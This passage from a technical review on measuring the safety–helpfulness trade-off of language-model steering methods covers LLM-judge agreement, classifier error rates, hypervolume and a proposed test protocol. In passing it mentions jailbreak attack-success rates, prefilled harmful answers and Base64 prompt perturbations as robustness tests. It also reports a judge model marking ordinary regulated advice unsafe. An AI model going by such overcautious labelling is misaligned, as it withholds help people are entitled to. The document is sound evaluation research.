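It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance and works with any number of judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used it to compare six judges on responses written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the raw agreement and then alpha for the English responses.

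| Label | Regulated advice and automated decisions | Violence, self-harm and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74%, −0.04 | 92%, 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90%, 0.19 | 90%, 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95%, 0.90 |

The judges agreed about the safety of responses involving regulated advice and automated decisions no more often than chance would predict. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. One judge could therefore rate a steering method safe on financial questions while another rated it unsafe.

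The judges agreed much more on violence and crime, but GPT-4o-mini had mostly refused those requests or given standard disclaimers, which are easy to classify. Steering can produce harder cases, such as the filtered answer described earlier that began with a disclaimer and went on to describe a Molotov cocktail. The study had no human labels, so it shows how much the judges disagreed but not which were right.

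Individual judges were also inconsistent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues changed only the tone, length or structure of a response, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety labels agreed 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Steering can also change a response's style, so the safety score could change even if the content stayed equally safe.

### How well judges match people

*PatchBench* uses the classifier WildGuard to detect refusals. Three people checked its refusal labels on 202 responses, and WildGuard agreed with their majority vote 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. The kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, so WildGuard did about as well as a person. The check did not cover WildGuard's judgments of harm.

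WildGuard missed 11 of 78 refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 124 responses. The PatchBench researchers argue that this bias affects every steering method equally and so doesn't change the ranking. To test this, let $m$ be the share of refusals that a classifier misses, $f$ the share of other responses that it wrongly flags, and $u$ the true refusal rate. The measured rate is then

$$f + (1 - m - f)\,u$$

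With $m$ at 0.14 and $f$ at 0.03, the measured rate could not exceed 86% even if a model refused everything. Yet unconditional steering reached 95.6% on harmful prompts with Qwen, and sampling error in the check is too small to explain the gap. WildGuard's error rate must therefore vary between methods, models or types of prompt. If it detects plain refusals more reliably than hedged ones, it will favour methods that produce plain refusals.

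Einbinder and colleagues' check, in which Llama mislabelled 24 of 280 responses, raises a similar issue. Llama rated up to 96% of filtered responses safe, so it must label nearly all truly safe responses correctly. If half of the 280 responses were unsafe, most of the errors must have been on those, and Llama would have rated about one in eight unsafe responses as safe.

*SARSteer* (2025), which steers models that take audio input, found the opposite error in its judge. In a check of 500 responses, the judge labelled 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe but missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. It often labelled a response unsafe because the topic was dangerous, even when the response itself was harmless. *SARSteer* concludes that its reported attack success rate is overstated and that its method's benefit is, if anything, understated.

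That conclusion holds if the judge's error rates stay the same after steering, in which case the formula above implies that every measured difference in attack success is about 15% smaller than the true one. But steering might replace refusals that discuss the dangerous topic with short ones that don't, which would remove the false alarms. The measured attack success rate could then fall from 48% to 39% even if 40% of responses were truly unsafe both before and after steering.

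Other checks found good agreement between judges and people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a judge and a human annotator agreed on whether each of 185 responses gave harmful help, with a kappa of 0.86. *Chain of Risk* (2026), another steering study, compared two judges with three people on 80 samples. For final responses, the correlation between judges and people was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.78 among the people themselves. Those judges scored responses against twenty written principles, which may have made their task clearer.

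People disagree about some responses, which limits how closely any judge can match them. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five language models with that of three people on 500 responses. The two votes had a kappa of 0.78 on whether a response was harmful, compared with 0.84 among the people. Of 39 disagreements over harm that were examined, 24 involved borderline severity, 10 depended on cultural context, and only 5 were clear errors by the language models. A more accurate judge could fix those five, but resolving the other 34 would require a more precise definition of harm.

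## Comparing whole trade-off curves or one fixed setting

Even with reliable judges, the ranking of two steering methods can change with their strength settings. Some researchers therefore compare whole trade-off curves. Others choose one setting in advance and test only that, because a deployed system runs at one setting.

### The case for each approach

Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, show that comparing models at one setting can make a change look like an improvement when it mostly trades helpfulness for safety. They trained a model for safety on 26,872 pairs of responses, then removed 577 pairs in which the preferred response looked clearly less safe than the rejected one and trained again with the same settings. The new model was significantly safer. They also varied the KL penalty and the length of training,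 and plotted safety against helpfulness. Models trained on the full and cleaned data mostly lay on the same frontier, so the gain in safety from cleaning came with the usual loss of helpfulness.

A curve can also show that a method has no good setting. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used a small safety-trained model to adjust the token probabilities of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Strong adjustment severely reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems, while weak adjustment left the model vulnerable to attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for it. A test at one strength would have shown only one of these failures. Reporting whole curves also stops researchers from reporting only the setting that favours their method.

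The argument for comparing methods at a single setting is that a developer has to choose the strength before users send their prompts. A curve measured on test prompts includes settings the developer might not have known to choose. Suppose a method works best at a coefficient of 1 on English prompts and 3 on Chinese prompts. A separate curve for each language would make the method look good in both, but a system that uses one coefficient for everyone will do worse in at least one language.

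### Putting curves on the same scale

The same steering coefficient can have very different effects depending on the steering direction. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They tested 100 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 88 directions reached the target, at coefficients from 2 to 10. The other 12 did not reach it even at 20, the highest value tested.

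Researchers can use the same idea to choose the points on a curve. They pick several safety levels, such as 88%, 92% and 96%, and search for the strength at which each method reaches each level. Einbinder and colleagues instead ran every method at five arbitrary strengths, which doesn't ensure that the curves cover the same range of safety.

The following example has two methods with two settings each.

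| Method and setting | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A, strong | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B, weak | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| B, strong | 0.95 | 0.40 |

None of these points dominates another. To compare the methods at equal safety, we can use each of two settings for a random half of the requests, which gives the average of their scores. At a safety of 0.85, method A then has a helpfulness of 0.65 and method B has 0.66. At a safety of 0.90, A has 0.60 and B has 0.53. Only B reaches a safety of 0.95. The better method therefore depends on how much safety the developer needs.

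Researchers can match methods on fidelity in the same way, but the methods' ranges of KL divergence may not overlap, as with MISVO and best-of-256.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume reduces a curve to one number, the area that its points dominate above a chosen reference point. For two settings with safety $s_1 < s_2$ and helpfulness $h_1 > h_2$, and a reference point $(r_s, r_h)$ below both, it is

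$$\mathrm{HV} = (s_1 - r_s)(h_1 - r_h) + (s_2 - s_1)(h_2 - r_h)$$

From the reference point (0.7, 0.3), method A scores $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.070$. The table shows how the ranking changes with the reference point.

| Reference point | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.070 | 0.064 | A |
| (0.7, 0) | 0.130 | 0.139 | B |
| (0, 0) | 0.620 | 0.601 | A |

B's area overtakes A's when the reference helpfulness falls below 0.18. Lowering the reference helpfulness adds a strip to each area, and B's strip is wider because B reaches a higher safety. Lowering the reference safety adds more to A's area, because A has the most helpful setting. More generally, a distant reference point favours extreme settings, as *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes.

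*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule that puts the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on the frontier for each measure. Here that gives (0.785, 0.37), and A beats B by 0.028 to 0.022. But the result now depends on which other methods are in the study. If we add a third method that refuses almost everything and scores (0.99, 0.05), the reference point moves to (0.781, −0.015), and B beats A by 0.088 to 0.075.

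Hypervolume has an important advantage over simple averages. If one curve is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, it gets the higher score, provided the reference point is low enough for the difference to count. Averages can rank the worse curve higher. Suppose one method has two settings, with (safety, helpfulness) scores of (0.95, 0.80) and (0.99, 0.20), and another has a single setting at (0.90, 0.75). The first method has the lower average helpfulness, 0.50 against 0.75, even though one of its settings is both safer and more helpful than the second method's only setting. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), a review of how software engineers compare such curves, describes the same problem and recommends removing solutions that nobody would use, then calculating the score.

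Setting the reference point at the lowest acceptable safety and helpfulness does this automatically. If a developer requires at least 0.7 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, A scores 0.030 and B scores 0.024, and B's strong setting adds nothing to its score. If the developer needs a safety of 0.95, only B qualifies.

Researchers who steer models towards several goals at once often use hypervolume to compare trade-off curves. *PARM* (2025) steers Alpaca-7B with a single reward model that takes the desired balance of helpfulness and harmlessness as an input. It tests eleven balances, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. It also reports the mean inner product, which weights each answer's two reward scores by the requested balance, adds them, and averages the sums across answers.

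| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups, which averages the weights of two fine-tuned models | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD, which combines the outputs of two fine-tuned models | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM, which steers with two separate reward models | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

PARM's hypervolume is 14% higher than GenARM's, but the size of such a lead depends on the reference point. In the earlier example, A leads by 9% when the reference point is (0.7, 0.3) and by 3% when it is (0, 0). GenARM has the second-highest hypervolume but the lowest mean inner product. Its results clustered together and left gaps, so a user who asked for a particular balance might not get it. Hypervolume doesn't reflect this problem because it ignores which setting produced each point.

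*UniARM* (2026) and *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) also use both measures. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) adds the score for the balance on which the method performs worst, which matters to a developer who has to commit to a single balance.

### FaithSteer-BENCH: one setting and three tests

*FaithSteer-BENCH*, published in March 2026, tests activation steering at a single setting. It compares four ways of computing a steering vector: contrastive activation addition, two methods that use principal component analysis, and ITI, which trains a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of activation. The main results cover Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 chat models on eight behaviours, including refusal and hallucination.

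For each method and model, the researchers chose the coefficient that gave the target answers the highest probability on calibration questions. They then kept it fixed for three tests:

- Control: the average probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the variance of the improvement across questions must not exceed 0.02.
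- Capability: average accuracy on four standard exams must not fall by more than 2 percentage points.
- Robustness: the method must keep at least 80% of the target answer's probability under the worst of six changed conditions.

The researchers report all three tests for two methods on refusal. In the table, "retained" is the share of the target probability that remained in the worst condition.

| Model | Method | Target probability (gain) | Capability change | Retained | Tests passed |
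|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Contrastive | 0.77 (+0.12) | +1.5 points | 66% | Capability |
| | ITI | 0.77 (+0.12) | −11.3 | 66% | None |
| Llama-2-13B | Contrastive | 0.75 (+0.08) | −0.5 | 64% | Capability |
| | ITI | 0.75 (+0.08) | −6.0 | 65% | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive | 0.66 (+0.04) | −1.8 | 76% | Capability |
| | ITI | 0.65 (+0.03) | −7.3 | 75% | None |
| Gemma-7B | Contrastive | 0.58 (+0.16) | +0.3 | 83% | Capability, robustness |
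| | ITI | 0.64 (+0.22) | −5.3 | 72% | None |

No combination passed the control test. Five of the six changed conditions altered the prompt, and the sixth used a vector computed from a tenth of the data. The next table gives the target probabilities for contrastive activation addition with each altered prompt. "Role" adds an introduction about an official evaluation, and "rule" tells the model to always side with humans. Base64 encodes the question as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

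| Model | Original | Role | Rule | Answers labelled 1 and 2 | Chinese | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The drops under Base64 don't show that steering failed, because there are no results for the unsteered models on the same prompts. Each question had two options, so we would expect a model that can't read the question to score near 0.5. Contrastive activation addition passed the robustness test on Gemma mainly because it started with weak control. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original. A method that starts at 0.70, the minimum for the control test, would need at least 0.56 on Base64 to pass both tests.

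Another weakness is that the researchers chose the coefficients based only on control. This can select a strong setting that damages capability even if a slightly weaker one would control the model nearly as well. ITI failed every capability test, but these results don't show whether it would also fail at a lower strength. The researchers acknowledge that one setting doesn't capture the full trade-off.

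The rule also seems to have led to a poor choice by its own standard. On Llama-2-7B, one of the methods based on principal component analysis lowered the target probability on seven of the eight behaviours at its selected coefficient of 20. The candidates included zero, which would have meant no steering.

A method could also exceed the variance limit by correcting only the questions that need it, which Einbinder and colleagues would consider ideal. Suppose steering raises the target probability by 0.5 on the 40% of questions that need correcting and leaves the rest unchanged. The average gain of 0.20 would pass, but the variance would be 0.06, three times the limit.

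Finally, every task is multiple choice, including those that test control, and Raj found that steering can work on such tests and still fail in written answers. The accuracies mostly move in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour. At that sample size, an accuracy of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.06, so some passes and failures could be due to chance.

### AxBench and the baselines that steering has to beat

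*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering with simpler alternatives. Gemma 2 models had to follow ordinary instructions while working one of 500 concepts into the answer. For each concept, the study tried 14 steering strengths, using five instructions to choose the strength and another five to test it.

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

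$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer that is full of the concept but otherwise useless, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67.

| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations | 0.741 |
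| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one steering direction from examples | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as the sparse autoencoder, which would look like a success if Wu and colleagues had not also tested prompting and fine-tuning. Given those baselines' scores, it is hard to see why a developer would use ReFT-r1 for this purpose. Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept score against the instruction score as strength varied, providing curves as well as a single result for each method.

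A baseline can also do badly because researchers set it up badly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled forum posts to match sparse autoencoder features to concepts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The features then scored close to LoRA, but still below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection matters to someone studying how models represent concepts, but a developer who wants the best results has no reason to exclude prompting. AxBench doesn't settle whether prompting is better for safety, because its users aren't trying to make the model ignore the prompt.

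### Broken answers, unequal computation and too few prompts

Strong steering sometimes makes a model repeat itself or produce nonsense, and how these broken answers are counted can change a trade-off curve. Khan and colleagues excluded them, which removed about 24% of the results at one layer. Suppose 24 of 100 answers are broken and 38 of the others are refusals. The refusal rate is 50% if the broken answers are excluded and 38% if they are kept. Keeping them can also distort the results, because if a harm classifier labels nonsense as safe, a method can raise its safety score by breaking the model. AxBench's harmonic mean avoids both problems by keeping broken answers and scoring them zero.

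Methods also differ in how much computation they use. Best-of-20 generates twenty drafts, while activation steering generates one. A comparison with equal computation may give a different winner, because activation steering could also be used to generate twenty drafts and the best one kept. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, recommend reporting total response time and peak memory use. A safety method can make generation faster. Wang and colleagues' final method did so by having the small model also draft several tokens at a time for the large one to check in parallel.

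Many apparent differences between curves are too small to distinguish from noise with the number of prompts used. In the example with methods A and B, suppose each point is an average over 500 prompts and the errors are independent. A's lead of 0.006 from the reference point (0.7, 0.3) then has a standard error of about 0.008, and B's lead of 0.009 from (0.7, 0) has a standard error of about 0.011. Each lead is smaller than its standard error, so neither shows that one method is better.

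Running both methods on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a difference. Suppose one method is safe on 90% of prompts and the other on 93%. With separate prompts, a study would need about 1,350 per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With shared prompts, it would need about 600 in total if the better method alone is safe on 5% of them and the worse method alone is safe on 2%. Comparing three methods requires three pairwise tests, and using a stricter significance threshold to account for them raises the number of shared prompts to about 800.

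Testing more settings can also make a method look better by chance. If five settings are equally helpful and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.022, the highest estimate will be about 0.026 too high on average. With twenty settings, the overestimate grows to about 0.042. Choosing settings on one group of prompts and measuring them on another removes this bias.

An overall safety score can also hide a weak category. Tran and colleagues tested 68 prompts in each of 66 categories and found models that were safe overall but often failed on adult content. If a category's safety rate is 90%, the standard error with 68 prompts is 3.6 points, so a test of this size can reveal serious failures but not small differences between methods.

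### A protocol for comparing three methods

The following protocol can compare best-of-N with LARA's penalty, value-filtered decoding, and CAST, which steers activations only when its gate opens. It produces the full trade-off curves and also tests one fixed setting.

1. Collect 800 harmful prompts, 800 harmless prompts that resemble them, and 800 ordinary requests for the final test. Collect a separate set of each kind for tuning.
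2. Add three baselines: the unsteered model, the same model with a written safety instruction, and a version fine-tuned for safety. Sample the unsteered model twice, to show how much its answers vary without steering.
3. On the tuning prompts, find the settings at which each method reaches five chosen safety levels. Best-of-N and CAST each have two settings to adjust, so keep the combination that is most helpful on harmless prompts at each level. Record any level that a method can't reach.
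4. Choose one operating point per method before looking at the test results. Take the most helpful setting that meets a required safety level, such as 95%, and loses no more than 2 points on mathematics problems with written solutions.
5. Run every setting on the same test prompts. Use two judges that played no part in steering, and check a sample of their labels against human ones. Count broken answers as unhelpful and report how many there were.
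6. Report similarity to the base model separately for prompts that it usually answers safely and prompts that it doesn't.
7. Record response time and peak memory. Then repeat the comparison at equal response time, for example by letting CAST write several drafts and keep the best.
8. Compare helpfulness on harmless prompts at each safety level. To measure the uncertainty, resample the prompts many times and recalculate all the curves each time. If the team reports hypervolume, it should set the reference point in advance at the lowest acceptable scores.
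9. Test the chosen operating points, without retuning, on translated prompts, new jailbreaks and prompts with added instructions. Run the unsteered model on them too, so that a prompt the model can't understand doesn't count as a failure of steering.

If the curves cross, the team should choose the method that is most helpful at the safety level it needs, provided the method's operating point also holds up on the changed prompts.
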